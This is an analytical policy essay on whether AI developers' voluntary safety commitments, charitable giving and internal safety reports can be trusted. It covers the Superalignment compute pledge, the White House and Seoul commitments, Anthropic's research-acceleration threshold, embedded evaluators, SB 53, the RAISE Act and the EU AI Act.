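The effect of giving on demand for regulation is also hard to isolate. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares amid increasingly negative public reactions to AI. If companies give more when they feel threatened, just as the chemical companies polluted less, then giving and demand for regulation will rise together. Someone who looked only at the trend might conclude that giving increases demand, even if demand would have risen faster without it.

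Americans do not seem ready to accept voluntary action in place of rules. In a June 2026 poll, voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of Americans had no trust in big technology companies to serve society's interests in developing data centres. Companies therefore have little goodwill to draw on, although a gift might also have more room to improve people's opinions.

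### Developers that ask for binding rules

Some AI company leaders and many of their employees are asking for more regulation. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't establish company policy. But it suggests that their companies' generosity had not persuaded them that voluntary action was enough.

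Anthropic's own position has become stricter. In February 2026, when it donated to a campaign group, it emphasised transparency. By July, Anthropic considered transparency alone insufficient because models were improving so fast. It wanted developers to test models that pose catastrophic risks, publish the results and submit the models to independent evaluation.

In November, a few weeks after Anthropic announced its charitable fund, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further by proposing a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI laboratories and allow the government to block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals include most of what accountability requires: evidence, outside judgment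 and serious consequences.

Anthropic announced its gift, and its chief executive then asked for stronger rules. This is poor evidence for the simple version of pre-emption, in which a company points to its good works as a reason not to pass a law. Anthropic's behaviour also fits badly with a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, in which companies lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from being "good citizens" where the rules fall short. OpenAI is a more mixed case, since its president has personally funded a network that wants light regulation.

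David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). On this view, Anthropic expects some kind of law and wants to write it.

Parella's *Levelling the Field Through Transnational Regulation* explains that a company may support regulation because it makes rivals bear compliance costs too. Suppose a law requires $100 million of testing a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of its revenue on the tests, and might already be doing them. A competitor with $500 million in revenue would spend 20%. The larger company could welcome the law because of this difference, even if the tests found no problems.

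Some of Anthropic's requests would help its business. In July it also called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one. Both measures would hurt Chinese competitors. Anthropic justifies them on national security grounds and may be right, but it would have a commercial reason to support them anyway.

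The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture. It would apply to a developer that already had a much stronger model, so it would hold back the leader most, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Amodei's plan also applies to frontier laboratories, which could spare small companies the highest testing costs. Much would depend on how the law defined a frontier laboratory and who wrote the tests.

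The plan might also pre-empt something stricter. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development, and a moderate law could satisfy people who would otherwise demand one. The AI Policy Institute found a similar pattern in a poll on data centres, where support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when respondents could choose standards instead. Adding an option to a poll almost always draws some support from the others, so the fall does not prove that anyone's opinion changed. Still, many people who say they want a ban may be willing to accept rules. If a binding law replaced a ban, Anthropic would have avoided the harshest outcome and the public would still have gained real accountability.

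The public leans towards Sacks's interpretation. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% said the rules AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 15% thought the motives were equally mixed. But 80% wanted the government to have the power to block the release of a risky system, which is close to what Anthropic has asked for, so people can distrust the company and still agree with much of its plan.

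Both readings can be true, because a rule that helps Anthropic against its competitors may also make AI safer. Asking for a law also risks little if Congress is unlikely to pass one, though Anthropic's $40 million in donations to the campaign group make its request more credible than a speech would. The company's response to an actual bill would be more informative. Legislators could exempt smaller developers, have people with no ties to Anthropic write the tests, and require more than the company already does. If Anthropic still supported the bill, the charge of capture would be much less convincing.

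## When safety commitments serve reputation

Many of AI developers' safety promises are still voluntary commitments, which no outside body can enforce. A voluntary commitment resembles a gift in that the company chooses to make it and may look better for it. But a gift is complete once it arrives, which a theatre given $300,000 can confirm by checking its bank account. A safety promise concerns how a company will make and sell its product, so its value depends on later behaviour that outsiders mostly cannot see.

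Breaking a safety commitment can also do more harm than breaking a charitable pledge. A theatre that never receives a promised grant is about as well off as one that was promised nothing, but someone who trusts a chatbot because its maker promised to test it may come to harm if the tests never happened.

### Safety work as a public benefit

Companies sometimes describe safety work and generosity together. When Anthropic announced its charitable fund, it listed the public-benefit work it would keep in-house: research on AI safety and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), applied biomedical research, and discounts on Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions. The OpenAI Foundation has made model safety a grant topic in a programme that also funds disease research.

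A discount is a favour, so Anthropic could end it next month without wronging anyone. The same goes for Claude Corps, a $150 million programme that will place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits for a year to help them use AI. According to AP's *Philanthropy Anthropic*, the company will evaluate the programme after its first year and then decide its future. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped to run it again, but she would breach no obligation by changing her mind. By contrast, for as long as a company sells a model, it owes the public tests of whether that model would help someone make a nerve agent, even after a bad quarter.

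Describing safety work as a gift rather than a duty also changes how people judge it. Suppose a model needs ten safety tests before release and its developer runs eight. People who see the developer as a benefactor would credit it with eight tests, while people who see it as a company with a duty would fault it for skipping two.

Some safety research deserves thanks. If Anthropic publishes an interpretability method that its rivals can use, it gives away something valuable. Its stated reason for grouping these activities was only that they all have both commercial and public value. A developer could avoid confusing obligations with gifts by listing what it must do before each release separately from the research it gives away.

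### A test for promises

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) defines ethics-washing as adopting ethical language, principles or governance structures mainly to look responsible, without substantially changing what the company does. Safetywashing means presenting work or promises as progress on safety when they do not reduce risk, or mainly reflect something other than safety. A company can safetywash sincerely, for instance if its researchers trust a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Frimpong's definition of ethics-washing depends on the company's main purpose, which outsiders can seldom establish.

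The promise itself is easier to judge, by whether it is specific, checkable, costly and hard to withdraw. "We take safety seriously" meets none of these criteria. A company could instead promise not to release a model until a named outside laboratory has run 12 listed tests and published the results. The company and its critics would agree on what counts as a breach, and anyone could look for the results. The tests might delay a profitable product. If the company had also signed a contract that only the laboratory could cancel, it could not drop the promise when a deadline approached.

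A promise constrains a company only if it makes the company do something it would not have done anyway. Developers already publish their models' capabilities as advertising, so a promise to do so would not constrain them. This test has limits, because a vague promise may be sincere, and a company could make a specific, checkable, expensive and irrevocable promise about a trivial danger.

### OpenAI's 20%

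In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Jeremy Kahn of Fortune spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said it had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

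Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute their account. Leike's public statement supports part of it. The evidence that the team faced a shortfall is therefore fairly good, but nobody outside the company can say how large it was.

Even if OpenAI had tried to keep its promise, the wording would have been a problem, because the 20% applied only to the computing power it had in July 2023. Suppose the company had 100,000 chips then. The team's share would have been 20,000, though it isn't clear whether the team would have had them for all four years or built up to them gradually. If the company had a million chips by the fourth year, 20,000 would be only 2% of the total. OpenAI could have kept its word while giving the problem a shrinking share of its computing power. A reader who saw "20%" in a headline would probably have imagined a much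 larger share.

OpenAI closed the team with more than three of the four years left, so a lawyer might argue that it had not yet broken the promise. If OpenAI had published how much computing power it gave to alignment research each year, this argument would have been unnecessary.

### The White House commitments

In the same month as OpenAI's announcement, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 had done.

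The commitments gave no criteria for success, so Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and eleven scored zero on it.

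The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. The company results match the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest score, each meeting two of the three indicators. The other two companies with any credit can therefore have met only one each. That makes eight indicators met out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

These scores depend on public evidence, so they are not rates of compliance. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, even though secrecy about security can be sensible. Publishing a reassuring page may earn a point even if the company has done little. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps when a company's other behaviour conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although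 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research even though it dissolved its Superalignment team during the study period. The point was fair because OpenAI had published other safety research, but a yes-or-no indicator cannot capture that a company broke a promise about how much safety research it would do.

The eighth commitment mixes safety duties with good works. It asks companies to support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, to help students and workers benefit from AI, and to help citizens understand the technology. A company could meet much of it with grants. Under this scheme, a cancer project earns the same point as a programme to stop employees stealing a dangerous model. Including the eighth commitment slightly lowered OpenAI's overall score, however, from 23 of 27 indicators (85%)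 to 25 of 30 (83%).

The study also cannot show what the commitments changed. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly if the White House had not asked. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within, say, six months on what they have done for each commitment, and make clear which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken.

### The Seoul commitments

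At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

The deadline was easy to check. In March 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. By that count, eight of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline. Musk's xAI published only a draft in February and said it would finish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed in May that xAI had missed its own deadline, and xAI published the finished framework in August.

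Publishing a safety commitment costs a company far less than holding back a model. It is also much harder to check whether a company holds back models when it should, because each company chose its own thresholds and usually judges for itself whether a model has reached them. If no developer ever cancels a release, the models may have been safe enough, or the thresholds may have been too high.

The commitments also called for openness about testing, and outsiders had more evidence to judge this by. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety document on the model until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments set no date for such documents, so both sides could cite the text in their favour.

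### Rewriting the frameworks

A framework's thresholds should change as researchers learn more. A rule a company wrote in 2023 might ban something harmless or miss a danger nobody had thought of. But if the company can rewrite the rule alone, it can also remove the rule when obeying it would hurt the company most.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. The clause has some logic, since one company's restraint does little good if another soon releases a system with the same risks. But it also means that the least careful developer can give a more careful one grounds to loosen its standards.

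In February 2026, according to Time magazine, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The pledge had been part of the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors carried on. In the new policy, the company instead promised regular public reports on risk.

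Kaplan may be right about the consequences of stopping alone. But the competition he described already existed in 2023, and the pledge had helped Anthropic build its reputation as the careful developer. People who chose to work there or buy its products because of the pledge could not undo those decisions.

Anthropic calls the policy "a voluntary framework". Its list of versions includes three later revisions that took effect within ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. To its credit, the company publishes marked-up copies that show the changes. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

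To judge whether a revision is self-serving, a reader could ask whether it loosened the rule, whether the company was close to the old threshold at the time, and whether anyone outside the company had to agree to it. The July threshold for AI research is not obviously self-serving by these tests, because Anthropic said four months later that it had met that threshold.

### Benchmarks that improve by themselves

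Some claims of safety progress rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities asked whether these benchmarks measure safety or just general ability.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score per model. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the test scores that best accounts for the differences between models. The capability score explained about three-quarters of the variation in the test scores. The paper then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

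Many of the safety rankings were close to the capability rankings. Models with higher capability scores did better on TruthfulQA, for example, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A developer that trained a larger model with no extra safety work could expect a better score on such a test, and could announce it as progress on safety. Not every measure improved with capability. More capable models contained more information useful for making weapons, so they were more dangerous by that measure. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

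A good objection to treating every safety benchmark that correlates with general capability as safetywashing is that greater capability can make a product safer. If weak models recommend fatal doses of medicine and strong ones do not, the improvement is a real safety gain. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties matter. They object to scarce safety researchers working on problems that ordinary progress would solve, and to companies taking credit for the solution.

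The correlations can also mislead. The companies with the most capable models tend to employ the most safety researchers, so benchmark scores might correlate with capability partly because of those researchers' work. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

A developer could mostly solve this problem by reporting how much a model's safety score exceeds what its general ability would predict. Suppose last year's model scored 72% and this year's scores 82%. If earlier models suggest that a model this capable should score 80%, the safety team's contribution is closer to two points than to ten.

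### How fast Anthropic's research was going

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed that any developer publishes about its own dangers. They are also the best-documented test of whether such reports can be trusted, because Anthropic let METR compare some of its public statements with what it knew.

The dispute concerns a threshold for research that AI accelerates. If AI helps build better AI, progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 policy sets the threshold at the point where Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than, say, more chips.

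| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic tells the public that AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR says that models from July may already have crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic says that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
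| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, on the basis of what it expects from future models |

METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, and agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had known only what was in the report.

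The problem in August was emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was real "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that calling it roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

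METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its best estimate, but the measurement was too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR later estimated about 2, and its staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Readers of the public report would have concluded that the company was under the line, although the private report showed that it might be over.

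It is hard to call this a lie, and Anthropic itself supplied the evidence that led to its correction. It gave METR the private report, internal data and interviews with staff, though no law obliged it to invite someone who might contradict it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), usually a severe critic of AI companies, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all.

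The public still had to take much of the correction on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, because a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous in careless hands. But the method would also be very valuable to a competitor, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial advantage decided a particular redaction.

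Anthropic had even more power over another review of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced different terms for evaluators. But readers who see only the reviews a company allowed cannot know how representative they are. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could have requested its own external review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

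The seemingly contradictory statements of 9 and 10 November may be consistent. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one document concerned a single model, while the other concerned where the company expected its research to go. Oddly, though, the clearest admission came in a filing for investors, who can sue over misleading statements. The general public, which would suffer in any catastrophe too, had received the more comforting version in August.

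### Language and authority inside the companies

Promises also depend on whether the people responsible for safety can stop anything. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied this from the outside through OpenAI's language. They collected 424 articles from the company's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025, and 30 research publications. Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word. The article that used such words most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title contained the word.

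"Safe" and related words appeared 64 times in 2022 and 687 times in 2024. Wilfley and colleagues see the discussion narrowing towards technical risk and away from justice and rights, and they connect this shift with ethics-washing.

The counts are weak evidence of how a company behaves. They are raw totals, so some of the rise may reflect longer or more frequent articles. "Safety" may also describe much of OpenAI's work better than "ethics" does, and a company that wrote constantly about ethics could behave worse. Still, the amount of safety talk can't be used as a sign of safety work, because mentions peaked in the year that OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team.

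Frimpong's study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using their governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. It proposes the term "ethics suppression" for oversight that still exists formally but no longer influences decisions. This can happen without anyone planning it. A company might keep its review team, along with the team's principles and web page, but cut the time the team has to examine a model from six weeks one year to six days the next because a competitor is about to release something similar.

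The idea explains how a company can make a promise sincerely and then fail to keep it. Frimpong's evidence that competition causes this is weaker. All four companies face intense competition and have had well-known disputes over safety, but Frimpong doesn't compare them with a developer under less pressure. Ordinary office politics might cause some of these disputes.

Former employees can sometimes describe what the documents omit. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

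Robinson was unusually well placed to know how the reports related to the decisions. But his is only one account, and people who resign in protest tend to be critical of their employer. OpenAI's reply would be more convincing if the company gave an example that outsiders could check, such as a release it had delayed, the problem that caused the delay and how it responded.

### Can reputation enforce a promise?

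Defenders of voluntary commitments can reasonably say that a company has a lot to lose by breaking its word. Customers, employees and investors may leave, and a company known for breaking promises will find it harder to get people to believe new ones. Whether that is enough to make a company keep its commitments depends heavily on how likely it is to get caught breaking them.

Suppose a developer could save $50 million by skipping some tests it had promised, but would lose $200 million in business if anyone found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss from skipping the tests is $20 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip them. If it had also promised to publish the results, the chance of discovery might be 60%. The expected loss would then be $120 million, and running the tests would be cheaper.

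| Promise | Specific | Checkable | Costly | Hard to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Partly: a number, but no method of counting | No | Yes | No |
| White House commitments | Mostly not | Only from what companies publish | Varies | No |
| Seoul: publish a framework by February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Seoul: hold back a model that is too dangerous | Depends on each company's thresholds | Rarely | Potentially very | No, since companies can revise the thresholds |
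| Anthropic's threshold for research speed | Mostly | Partly, with METR's help | Depends on what the company does next | No |

Concern for reputation is most effective at making companies keep promises that anyone can easily check, such as the Seoul deadline. xAI finished its framework after a watchdog drew attention to the delay, although it might have done so anyway. The most demanding promises, such as holding back a model or handing over a fifth of a company's chips, are also the hardest to check, and companies could withdraw any of the five promises without much difficulty.

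Public commitments are useful to critics even when companies break them. Nobody could have accused OpenAI of under-resourcing its alignment team if it had never promised a specific amount. Because Anthropic had put its threshold in writing, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, could use METR's findings to argue that the company had already crossed it. She published this argument four days before Anthropic said that it had met the threshold.

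Regular reporting can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. The August risk report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous requests, that the company had missed for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports but was now grateful for them, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose.

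That kind of honesty is fragile if reputation is its only support. Anthropic was criticized for the classifier gap because it had reported it, while a rival with the same fault and no risk report would have escaped criticism. If journalists and customers punish admitted failures more than silence, a company protecting its reputation will make vaguer promises and publish less. Critics can reduce this problem by reserving their harshest criticism for developers that disclose nothing.

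A company also has to maintain its reputation with more than one group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so that it sounds more like a normal business. Releasing a model on schedule might impress an investor but disappoint a worried parent who wanted the developer to wait. Shareholders can sell as soon as they hear bad news, but many of the people a model could harm were never customers, so they have no business to withdraw.

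A company also loses its reputation after it has broken the commitment. That may be soon enough if the company missed a deadline for publishing a document, because it can still publish the document. But the loss would be of little use after a release that helped someone start an epidemic.

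## Binding oversight, and giving designed to support it

Unlike concern for reputation, a law can require evidence in advance and penalise harm to people who were never customers. California, New York and the European Union (EU) now have laws that cover the most powerful AI models.

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote before he ran for Congress. The main duties in both fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The EU's AI Act sets duties for all "general-purpose" models and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train poses such a risk.

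| Law | Status | Main disclosure duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar publications; report serious incidents within 72 hours | New York's attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
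| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 | Publish a summary of training data; give technical documents to the EU's AI Office on request; report serious incidents if the model poses systemic risk | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

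Congress could still override the two state laws, as the super PAC network Leading the Future wants it to.

### Standards and evidence

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but does not specify how safe a model must be. This makes a voluntary commitment enforceable for as long as the company keeps it in the framework. A company that changes its framework in an important way must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but does not need outside approval. A developer could therefore comply by promising very little. The RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, has the same weakness.

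The EU's standard is stricter. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. A code of practice fills in the details, and a company can follow it or show that it complies with the rules in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Even under the code, each company largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

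SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. In a dispute like the one over how Anthropic's August risk report described the speed of its research, the attorney general could ask a court whether the statement was misleading. Anthropic would have a decent defence, since the statement matched its best estimate, but a judge would decide, rather than the company or its critics.

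SB 53 also requires developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see, and it protects employees who report dangers. But developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the law does not require them to let outsiders test their models. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual independent audits.

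### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI began as a charity, so when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed its restructuring in October 2025, they attached conditions that no other AI developer has to meet. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes these as concessions to protect charitable assets, prioritize safety and keep the company in California.

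The most important condition is who can stop a release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reports that California's memorandum with OpenAI lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The memorandum also confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Delaware required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

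These conditions are stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because OpenAI cannot escape them by rewriting its safety framework. Both attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. But their offices specialise in law, so they would find it easier to prove that the committee never met than that it should have stopped a particular model.

According to Stokel-Walker, Sam Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe to release, advised by an internal group that assesses each model's risks. The committee can intervene, but the public may not learn whether it ever has. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public.

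OpenAI's history shows that a formal power can be hard to use. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about AI safety, so the episode did not test whether the board could stop a dangerous model. But a committee that delays a valuable release may face the same opposition from employees and investors.

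### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October that six staff from the nonprofit METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

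OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison fits their access but not their authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss, and that can order the bank to change what it does. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and no law requires either company to invite them back.

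This could affect what evaluators write. An organisation that depends on access to a laboratory has something to lose from a harsh report, just as a newsroom hoping for another grant does. OpenAI's use of four evaluators offers some protection, since one may report what another leaves out. But if OpenAI chooses the evaluators for a second phase after reading the first reports, it could drop the harshest of the four without breaking any promise.

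Who funds evaluators also matters. METR has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donations, so philanthropy already funds some of the best outside evidence about AI developers. Goodfire, a start-up that is one of OpenAI's assessors, has a financial link to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which took part in its 2025 funding round. Neither fact discredits anyone's findings, but readers should know both.

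### Fines and the power to stop a release

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, about every eight minutes. Fines for several violations would add up, and the publicity might cost more than the fine, but the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company from a release it expects to be worth billions. The EU's maximum fine is much more serious. At 3% of annual turnover, it would be $1.8 billion for a company with $60 billion in turnover.

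The European Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it or order a recall, which officials cannot do under either state law. Such an order would apply only in the EU, and the Commission would need good evidence to defend it in court. The Commission has had this power only since August 2026, so it is too early to say how willing it will be to use it.

A public benefit corporation has a legal duty to consider the public, but members of the public cannot sue to enforce it. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, and at a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million worth was about 24,000 shares. A parent whose child was harmed would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit.

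### Four ways to separate money from the company

Oversight costs money. Regulators need engineers who can test models, and evaluators need salaries that do not come from the companies they assess. AI developers have plenty of money, so the problem is how to use it for oversight without letting them control how it is spent. Other industries have tried at least four arrangements for doing this.

| Design | Who controls the money | Is payment compulsory? | Power over the company |
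|---|---|---|---|
| California's health-insurer conversions | Separately governed foundations | Yes, as the price of becoming a for-profit company | None |
| Anti-smoking foundation from the 1998 tobacco settlement | A board of state officials and public health experts | Yes, under the settlement | None |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | The foundation, which controls the company | No, but the foundation already owns its stake | Controls most of the votes |
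| Levy on a regulated industry | Government | Yes, by law | Depends on the regulator |

In the 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit company called WellPoint and at first resisted giving the public the value of its assets. Regulators and consumer groups objected, and in 1996 more than $3 billion went to two new foundations. One of them, the California HealthCare Foundation, received WellPoint shares, sold them gradually and passed 80% of the proceeds to the other, the California Endowment. Both foundations therefore stopped depending on the insurer's success.

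Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the insurer conversions established that nonprofit assets belong to the public and need independent governance. OpenAI and its foundation, she said, are instead tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". But the foundations created by the conversions had no say in how WellPoint treated its patients. Copying this design in full would have given OpenAI a richer and more independent charity while removing the nonprofit's power over its models. Critics who want the nonprofit to have both independence and control are asking for more than the insurer conversions provided.

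Compulsory funding can come with awkward terms, as it did for the American Legacy Foundation, which ran the "truth" campaign. The settlement required about $1.45 billion for public education in the first few years, but made later payments depend on the participating companies keeping at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. They lost some sales to smaller companies, and the payments stopped after 2003. The settlement also forbade the foundation to "vilify" tobacco companies. One of them, Lorillard, claimed that the "truth" advertisements did so, and the dispute lasted until Delaware's highest court ruled for the foundation in 2006. A similar fund for AI should have payments fixed in advance and no clauses that protect the payers from criticism.

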